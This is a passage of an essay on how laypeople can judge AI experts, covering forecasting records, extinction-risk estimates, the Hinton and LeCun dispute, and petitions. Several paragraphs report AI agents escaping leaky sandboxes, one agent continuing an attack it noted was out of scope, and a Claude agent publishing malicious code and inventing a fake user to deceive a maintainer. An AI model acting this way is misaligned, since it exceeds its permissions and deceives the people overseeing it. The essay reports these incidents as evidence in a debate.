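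The difficulty with *mechanism* is unusual. A trained network is extremely regular, because the same arithmetic on the same numbers gives the same result. Researchers also get quick feedback on small questions, as Transluce did when it corrected the 9.11 mistake. But they have no known correct explanations to check theirs against, and Cammarata's first reading of the cat-and-car neuron went uncorrected for years. So Toner's experts were right about whole models, but some people are experts on particular neurons and on the methods for studying them.

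*Forecasting progress* depends heavily on how far ahead the forecaster looks. A forecaster who predicts next spring's score on a well-defined test can extend a trend, find out the answer in a few months and learn from any mistakes. Transformative AI, if it comes, will arrive once, so nobody can practise predicting it. Kahneman and Klein mention a long study by Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated specialists' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. They blame the task more than the people, because large historical developments are too complex to foresee.

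Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), a well-known attempt to show the same thing for AI, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and reported that experts' predictions contradicted each other and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) traced the apparent similarity between experts and non-experts to a mistake in constructing and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removed a piece of evidence that expertise is useless for this question, but it provided no evidence that expertise helps. AI Impacts, a project that studies such forecasts, guessed that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. It also suspected a bias towards early dates, partly because optimists are more likely to become AI experts.

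*Social effects* are the hardest to predict, because they depend on laws, prices, habits and other people's decisions as well as on the models. Economists do know something about effects they have already measured. Lichtenberg cites a Goldman Sachs finding from March 2026 of a median productivity gain of 30% in customer support and software, but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole economy. Mollick's "nobody knows anything" is therefore an exaggeration, but it is a fair warning to someone who wants to buy a plan for a whole company. A support desk can count how many complaints it settles in a day, while a firm that reorganises itself around AI may wait years for a result and will then have trouble separating the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

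Questions about what to do with AI involve more than one kind of expertise. Fileva gives the example of epidemiologists who recommended lockdowns in 2020. They knew about the virus, but a lockdown also affects jobs and mental health, and epidemiologists have no special standing to decide how much each of those matters. An AI engineer who says that a country should slow down or speed up AI development is in the same position. The engineer may well be right, but the advice also depends on economics, politics and values, which people don't learn by training models.

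### Probabilities of catastrophe

Some specialists estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and some governments take these estimates into account. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not. They say that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for the risk of extinction from AI.

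Forecasters can argue from past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call those similar drivers a reference class. People have proposed reference classes for extinction by AI, including the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

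A good theory may make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ended a human civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, because physics relates the size of an impact to its frequency and effects. There is no accepted theory of this kind for AI, whose development depends on technical progress and how people govern it.

Forecasters are left with personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the specialists said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few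 people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor say the forecasters' written reasons were the same sort of speculation anybody might offer.

Trusting the forecaster with the better record may not help with rare events, because a tendency to overestimate their probability would hardly show in the record. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%, so they differ only on the one event in a hundred whose true probability is under 1%. Under the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, F's average advantage is roughly 0.01², or 0.0001 per forecast. Luck makes the scores vary far more, with a variance of about 0.1. After N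 forecasts each, the random error in the average is about √(0.1/N), so N must be well over 10 million for this error to be much smaller than 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell F and G apart.

The number is so large because the two forecasters predict different events, and so have different luck. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every question was about an event with a true probability under 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, which is a lot but not hopeless. The lack of a reference class is the more serious problem, because skill at predicting 1,000 other rare events may not carry over to predicting extinction by AI.

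In a comment beneath the essay, one reader made the good point that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse. They answer in a footnote that those who want governments to restrict people's freedom bear the burden of proof. This is a political principle, and someone who thinks governments must also guard against dangers they can't measure may reasonably reject it.

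Forecasters also point out that without numbers, people have to rely on words like "unlikely", which different people understand very differently. Two people who give estimates of 1% and 10% at least know that they disagree, and can ask what evidence would bring them closer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people interpret numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled the experts when she put the chance of AI doom at 15% and called herself an optimist.

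Their position is also narrower than their title may suggest. They accept forecasts of milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs, if the question is precise, and they think a good record on such questions is evidence of skill. Since they wrote, new evidence has emerged about small-scale loss of control, including the break-ins by Claude models. This evidence is useful for understanding how current models fail, but much less so for estimating the chance of extinction.

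Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right on their central point, that nobody has shown expertise, in Goldman's strong sense, on the probability of an AI catastrophe. This weakens the authority of low estimates as much as high ones, because a specialist who says one in a million has no better method than one who says 10%.

### Experts who disagree

Specialists disagree widely about where AI is heading, and some people take this as proof that there are no experts. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey describes how philosophers have made this argument about morality and politics. If two supposed experts disagree, and each regards the other as equally likely to be mistaken, neither has a good reason to prefer their own belief, so both should suspend judgement. Continuing to hold their beliefs would be irrational, and an irrational belief is not knowledge. Since experts are people who know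 things, a field full of such disagreement has no experts.

The argument applies at most to questions on which people disagree. AI specialists with very different forecasts for 2035 can agree on how to calculate a model's loss. They may also agree on many secondary questions, including which experiments would settle their dispute. Even on a disputed question, one side may be right and may reliably give correct answers, whether or not philosophers would call this knowledge.

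When experts disagree, a layperson can't tell which side has knowledge. Fileva advises laypeople to assume that each expert then has at best an expert opinion, not expert knowledge. Chemists agree that a benzene molecule has six carbon atoms in a ring, so a layperson can take this as known. Specialists disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, so a layperson can take any one specialist's date only as an opinion, even if it later turns out to be exactly right.

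Lackey thinks the problem looks hopeless only because philosophers have treated experts as authorities. On that view, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends, a layperson who has found an expert should replace their own reasons on the subject with the expert's word instead of weighing the two together. The main argument for this view is that amateurs make more mistakes when they add their own judgement. Zagzebski cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern and guess green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

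But if an expert's word replaces all of a person's other reasons, the person has no way to notice when the expert says something absurd. Zagzebski's own example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. She answers that the patient would stop regarding the doctor as an authority, but Lackey points out that the patient could only do this by weighing the advice against what they already knew about pills. The view also gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other, as they normally do about AI. And a person who follows the expert except when the expert is clearly wrong will do better than the rats.

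Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers. An adviser's word is evidence, sometimes very strong evidence, and the listener weighs it with everything else they know. Jurors do this when the prosecution and the defence each call a scientist. An adviser must also be able to answer questions. Lackey describes a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, knowing only that a competent colleague said so. The diagnosis is correct, but she can't tell the patient what the scan showed if he asks. Lackey thinks she should not have stated the diagnosis so flatly. An AI researcher has the same fault if their only argument for a prediction is that people inside the laboratories believe it.

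This suits AI well, because much of the help specialists can offer is with secondary questions. A good adviser can say what a test measured, what it left out and what would change their mind, even if they can't say what AI will do to the world. Disagreement between advisers can even be useful, because it gives the listener more evidence to weigh.

Lackey argues that even a complete novice, with nothing to weigh the advice against, may have evidence about the adviser. If that evidence is strong enough, it can justify believing almost anything the adviser says on the subject. She also suggests looking for advisers who explain things clearly, listen well and keep an open mind, since a layperson can recognise these qualities without knowing who is right. These qualities make someone a better adviser, but a clear and patient person can still be wrong about AI, and Lackey accepts that a wholly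 unreliable adviser is no expert, however well they explain. A layperson who hears two good explanations of opposite conclusions still has to find out which adviser is more reliable.

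## How can a layperson tell which specialist to believe?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Hinton and LeCun now publicly disagree about where that work is leading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence, AI more intelligent than people, was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Six weeks earlier, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quoted LeCun saying he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that later in October he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction.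 He said that current AI was not clever enough to control humanity, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

LeCun mostly has today's models in mind and Hinton has later ones, so they are partly talking about different things. But they also disagree about whether people know how to make very capable AI safe, and most of their listeners cannot work out the answer for themselves.

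Goldman asks whether a layperson can have good reason to trust one supposed expert over another without becoming an expert. He compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. He accepted that people can gain knowledge this way, but they don't have the expert's reasons and usually could not assess them, so those who trust the right expert are lucky. Other philosophers hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to. Goldman points out that this doesn't help when two experts disagree, as Hinton and LeCun do, because nobody can believe both.

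Goldman replies to Hardwig that a layperson can lack an expert's reasons and still have reasons to think they are good. A man with his eyes closed may reasonably believe someone who names the make and colour of each passing car. If he then opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, he should stop believing the speaker, and he needs no knowledge of cars to see why. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, their interests, and their past record.

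### Judging an argument from outside

Some statements in an expert's argument are *esoteric*, meaning the listener cannot tell from their own knowledge whether they are true. Others are *exoteric*, and the listener can check them. An esoteric statement can be in plain words. For example, anyone can understand Hinton's statement in Toronto that a system trained to give answers people like will not necessarily pursue the goals they intended, but few people can check whether it is true.

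Laypeople can seldom verify a specialist's argument, because so many of its premises depend on specialist knowledge. Goldman thinks they can sometimes learn from the way a debate goes. Suppose one specialist answers every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never answers back. The listener cannot tell whether the answers are correct, but a likely explanation for the pattern is that the first specialist knows the subject better. Goldman calls this one-sided pattern dialectical superiority and regards it as a sign of expertise, not proof. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce those too.

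Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that laypeople can tell genuine experts from people who only sound like experts. In the public argument over climate change, people paid to spread doubt prepared convincing rebuttals. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

Hinton and LeCun spoke separately that autumn, one in a lecture and the other in interviews, so listeners could not see how either would answer the other's points. They could still check a few premises. LeCun said that in the recent incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were leaky. He has a point about the sandboxes, as Anthropic's configuration error showed.

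LeCun's claim about the agents holds up less well, because it explains how they got out but not what they did next. One of the OpenAI agents noted that the attack was out of scope and carried on. At the Toronto event, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings, described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent published malicious code. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent invented a second user to vouch for its request, which nobody had asked it to do.

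None of this settles whether people could control a far more capable system. Hinton argues that nature has few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. A layperson can roughly check that premise by thinking of animals. The disputed step is whether it tells us much about machines that people design, and laypeople are badly placed to judge that.

### How much agreement adds

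A layperson can also ask what other specialists think. How much the answer is worth depends on how they came to agree.

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer, and a listener who starts out thinking that both are equally likely. A specialist who is right 70% of the time on such questions says yes, so yes is now 70% likely. Then two more specialists, equally reliable, say yes as well. If the three are independent, the chance that they all say yes is 0.7³, or 0.343, when the true answer is yes, and 0.3³, or 0.027, when it is no. The probability of yes is therefore

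0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 93%

If the other two specialists merely repeat whatever the first one says, they would have agreed whether the claim was true or not. Their agreement adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 70%.

Goldman argues more generally that a second specialist's agreement adds support only if that specialist is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Even someone who agrees with the first only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the first is right or wrong. Goldman compares such opinions to a rumour, which is no more credible the fourth time someone hears it.

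Coady (2007) objects in *When experts disagree* that opinions can add weight without being independent, and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who would have noticed an error adds evidence by continuing to follow. Suppose such a person always agrees with the specialist when the specialist is right, and rejects half of the specialist's mistakes. Their agreement raises the probability that the specialist is right from 70% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 82%. Two such followers who notice mistakes separately raise it to about 90%, nearly as good as three independent specialists. Goldman also counts a critical follower as partly independent, so a listener needs to know how many followers are critical.

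Coady does think there is some truth behind Goldman's principle, and uses economists' work on information cascades to explain it. Suppose specialists announce their opinions one after another, and the first two independently say yes. The third privately leans towards no but, seeing two opinions against one, reasonably says yes. Everyone after that has the same reason to say yes. A listener who hears a hundred specialists say yes has therefore learned only what the first two thought. If each specialist is right 70% of the time, yes is about 84% likely to be correct, however many others agree.

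Of the three prize-winners, only LeCun is not deeply worried about AI. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that Hinton and Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that September in warning that automated AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. But the signatories of a joint paper have not each made a separate discovery. Goldman thinks people in one field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they have not influenced each other. Similarly, the majority in the 2025 survey, who doubted that current approaches would lead to human-level AI, roughly shared LeCun's view of language models, and some of them may well have got it from him.

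When specialists are split like this, counting them is a poor guide, because a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. But Levy argues that outsiders can hardly ever judge independence. Scientists constantly and rightly depend on each other. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution largely on trust, and co-authors often cannot repeat each other's work. Only someone who knows the field can tell when this dependence has gone too far, so dissenters can always accuse the majority of groupthink. LeCun does something similar when he blames the fears inside AI laboratories on effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI. A layperson can find out that several of Anthropic's founders had links to the movement, but it is much harder to find out how much those links explain what they believe.

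### What a signature shows

Campaigners often collect signatures to show agreement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed it, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

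The organisers of the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI wanted to make it widely known that many experts took the danger seriously, and they succeeded. But the statement gives no probability, so a person who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside one who put it at 50%. Nobody knows how many people saw it and declined to sign, so unlike a survey, it can't show what proportion of those asked agreed.

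People also sign things they only half believe. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed a different letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They sent 143 emails, heard from 37 people and interviewed 21. Few had signed because they agreed with all or even most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a well-known computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of it. Hardly anyone expected a pause, and many wanted developers, governments or the public to pay attention. The sample is small and these people chose to reply, but John Carmack made a similar admission about the claim that opacity had been "resolved". A signature is weaker evidence that someone believes a particular claim when the text makes many claims.

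In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised and published another statement, this time against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that suits it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people signed at the launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement, was now the target. The law professor Laurence Tribe, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, signed both statements.

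*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI. Their agreement is some evidence for the statement, because they are unlikely to have copied from each other or to share a mistaken theory. However, the statement makes several charges, and Verdon may have signed because of the lobbying and Meindertsma because of the race. If so, each charge has fewer supporters than the list suggests.

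Many of the letter's signatories have no special knowledge of AI, including about a dozen mathematicians, two novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the letter concerns the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. Readers can check some of that conduct for themselves. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy could have obliged it to pause development even if its competitors carried on, and it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the two versions, so the signatures of three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal add no evidence that the policy changed. Readers cannot check for themselves whether the change made Anthropic's models more dangerous, and only a few of the signatories have any authority on that question.

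### Degrees, prizes and laboratory posts

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement. Examiners grant degrees to students who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider basic, so a degree is only as reliable as the examiners' own knowledge. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which found many credentials but much less expertise.

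A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder can train and analyse models. No university can certify that someone can predict whether a superintelligent AI would stay under control, because nobody has yet shown that ability. Similarly, the Turing Award judges honoured Hinton and LeCun for deep learning, not for their opinions about its consequences. The prize is a reason to believe either man over a stranger about how networks learn, but not a reason to prefer one man's views on the consequences to the other's. Levy observes that in long-running disputes both sides usually have excellent credentials.

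A job at an AI laboratory shows that an employer found someone useful for building, testing or selling models, and it gives that person access to things outsiders cannot see. It does not show that anyone has examined their views about the future. The lack of a credential also means little in a field this young. Chris Olah, who did as much as anyone to start interpretability research, has no university degree.

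### Who gains from being believed

If two people contradict each other and only one of them has a reason to lie, it is common sense to believe the other. Goldman adds that interests can also distort the opinions of sincere people. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to notice, because the colleagues a layperson might consult share it too. For example, researchers who compete for money may all get used to exaggerating their results.

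Staff at AI laboratories have the best information because they work with models months before the public sees them. A person who ignored everyone with a stake in AI would lose most of the first-hand evidence about unreleased models. But these staff have a lot at stake, and many own shares in their employer. Shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale, ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) put the company's expected value at about $1.4 trillion.

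It isn't obvious whether that money gives them a reason to warn the public or to reassure it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the statement against Anthropic, told The National that the company's leaders warn the public about uncontrollable self-improving AI while boasting to investors that it is their "competitive advantage". If he is right, warnings of danger can also advertise a powerful product. But LeCun calls such warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. When a stake could explain either a warning or a reassurance, knowing about it doesn't help a layperson choose between them.

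It is more useful to ask whether a claim helps or harms the person who makes it. By that test, Anthropic's disclosure of its models' break-ins is fairly credible, as are the laboratories' admissions of how little they understand. A laboratory that hints at an astonishing unreleased model has much to gain, though outsiders can usually test the claim once the model is released. Laboratory staff therefore deserve a good deal of trust when they report what a model did, especially if it is embarrassing, but less when they say what governments should do. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for slower development of AI. A slowdown might well be wise, but it could also suit companies that are already ahead.

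Their call came days after Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of putting the race ahead of safety. Former employees are often the most useful witnesses because they have seen how the company works and no longer have to please its leaders. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and some still own shares in the company.

Critics have stakes as well. LeCun says that AI needs completely new systems that understand the physical world, and he will find investors for his company, AMI Labs, more easily if they think that language models are limited. The signatories against Anthropic include founders of other AI companies, the heads of campaign groups that depend on public concern about AI, and the chief executive of the Authors Guild, whose members' books AI companies have used for training. Hinton appears to have less at stake. He told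 the Toronto audience that for most of his career he and his colleagues had assumed that machines more intelligent than people would be a good thing. Few scientists enjoy saying that their life's work may be dangerous, so he is probably sincere, though he could still be wrong.

### Claims that have come due

Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be a layperson's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anyone can check later. Hardly anyone can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a layperson can conclude that this person knows something about eclipses, without learning any astronomy. The same applies to repairs. There are countless ways to treat a broken air conditioner, so a technician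 who gets one after another working again is not guessing.

Once laypeople have identified a few experts by their track records, they can place some trust in the people those experts have trained or recommend. Credentials and agreement among experts are then better reasons for trust than they would be on their own.

Levy replies that specialists' track records are harder to judge than they seem. A driver can tell that the new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find out, the driver would have to compare many mechanics and many similar cars. In serious disputes, experts often disagree even about what happened. Economists and epidemiologists still argue about whether the lockdowns of 2020 did more good than harm.

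Predictions about what AI models will soon be able to do can be checked quickly, and forecasters have started to track how accurate such claims are. Claims about danger are rarely so easy to check. Christiano said in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". If none has happened by November 2029, he may still have been right, because a high risk is not a certainty. LeCun's view is even harder to test, because every uneventful year fits both his view and the view that the danger is a little further off.

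A layperson can't choose between LeCun and Hinton by their records on related questions either. In 2023, LeCun signed the false claim that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. Hinton says he used to think superintelligence was further away than he thinks now.

### Whether to pick a winner

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that ordinary citizens can judge which experts to trust, even though they cannot judge the science. She proposed that they consider an expert's place in a hierarchy that rises from people with a first degree in the subject to those with a doctorate, then active researchers, then the leaders of the field. Citizens should also look for signs of dishonesty, such as undisclosed conflicts of interest, and check whether experts in the field agree. Finally,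 they should consider whether someone argues responsibly. A person who keeps repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutations fails this test, however smoothly they speak. Anderson thought most of this required only a simple web search.

Levy accepts that criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's are the right ones, but thinks the trouble is that people on every side already use them. Fox News viewers who see a professor doubt climate change take the professor's title as a sign of expertise, just as New York Times readers do with the professors quoted there. Both groups are extending trust from institutions they already believe in to someone new. However carefully they check, whether they end up believing the right specialists depends on whether those institutions are reliable.

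Levy compares laypeople who try to go further to "epistemic trespassers", experts who pass judgement outside their own field, as epidemiologists do when they weigh a lockdown's effect on jobs. A layperson who decides whether climate scientists are independent enough of each other, or whether their grants have corrupted them, is doing the same thing with less training. Levy concludes that laypeople should stop trying to solve the two-expert problem and that the most they can do is trust well, which he admits may not be very useful advice. He would rather societies made reliable sources easier to recognise. When towns grew too large for customers to know their shopkeepers, governments and trade associations found ways to vouch for the quality of goods, and he thinks information now needs something similar.

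Levy seems right about the main dispute between Hinton and LeCun. Both belong to the scientific mainstream, so trusting the mainstream gives a person no reason to believe one over the other. But someone who can't tell which of them is right can't share LeCun's complete lack of worry, because even a modest chance that Hinton is right would be worrying.

Levy is too pessimistic about narrower questions. He says that where a record is easy to read, people will usually have read it already and settled the dispute. That may be true of climate change, which people have argued about for decades. But disputes about AI are much newer, and companies release new models every few months, so anybody may be able to check a claim that only specialists could judge a few months earlier.

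## Whose forecasts about AI have been right?

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top secondary-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance and experts in the tournament's subjects had given it 8.6%. The experts came closer, but one question isn't enough to show that they are better forecasters.

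### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters often use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters score (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts score about 0.84. Someone who knew nothing about AI and said 50% would score 0.25. Someone who said 99% because they had misunderstood the question would score almost zero.

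One event can't rank these people, because unlikely things sometimes happen to forecasters who were right to call them unlikely. If the true chance was q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) comes from luck and is the same for everybody. The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's own error. It is zero only when p equals q, so over many questions people do best by stating the probability they believe. Suppose the chance of a gold medal, as things stood in 2022, was 10%. The experts could then expect a score of about 0.090 and the superforecasters 0.096. The person who said 50% could expect a much worse 0.25, but would still have beaten both groups one time in ten.

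### Experts against superforecasters

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and that September the institute published a study of who had got them right.

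Both the experts and the superforecasters greatly underestimated how well AI models would do on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The experts had given the models' actual results a 21% chance on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 44% on QuALITY, while the superforecasters had given them 9%, 7% and 20%. Averaged over these three results and the Olympiad, the experts' probability was about 25% and the superforecasters' about 10%.

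Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. One reason may be that the experts expected faster technical progress in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

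A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about third from the bottom out of 100. A layperson's unaided forecast is therefore usually less accurate than a specialist's. But the individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two rules that anyone can apply: assuming that nothing will change, and assuming that the current trend will continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have produced a very poor forecast for the Olympiad.

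Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups did. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

### What AI researchers used to expect

AI researchers once looked remarkably good at forecasting AI. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. Alexander later graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Their dates were too early for six milestones, too late for six, and exactly right for the essay, which they had predicted for 2023.

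Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers. By the time Alexander graded it, nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and none had come later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. This suggests they were poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence didn't match how often they were right. The comparison is a little unfair, because so soon after a survey only early arrivals can be counted. But well-calibrated researchers should have had only about three such surprises among 32 milestones.

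Some of the nine had already happened before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and reached five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that in both years the researchers chose dates that sounded reasonable: about three years away for something easy, five to ten for something harder, and fifty for something very hard. In 2016 those guesses happened to be about right. Their answers also depended on the wording. When Grace asked in 2016 when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2061, compared with 2138 when she asked about every *occupation*.

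ChatGPT changed many researchers' minds. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that by the 2023 survey, researchers' median date for machines that could do every task had moved 13 years earlier.

### Hours at 80%, not 50%

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and it also surveys the public.

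The panel, too, has tended to underestimate AI progress. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. As a reader pointed out in a comment below the article, this was a smaller leap than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while four earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems.

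In spring 2026 the panel forecast a measure called the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon, defined the same way, is much shorter.

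The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, gives median survey forecasts for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026: 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast and within 25 minutes of the other two.

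METR's newest measurements would exaggerate the panel's miss if compared directly with its forecast, which was for the 80% horizon rather than the 50% one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, had complained in May that people were panicking over a 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview without noticing that it was also for 50% success. That figure was about five times the same model's 80% horizon. If the ratio was similar in November, the 80% horizon would be a little over five hours, about one and a half times what the experts expected.

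This estimate is rough, and so are the measurements behind it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The growth rate is much more certain, because the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The panel probably underestimated the speed of progress again, but by much less than a comparison with 27 hours suggests.

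The superforecasters seem to have learned from their earlier misses. In 2022 they expected less of AI than the experts did. But in the 2026 survey they expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, earlier than the experts (2030) or the public (2037).

### The people who expected more

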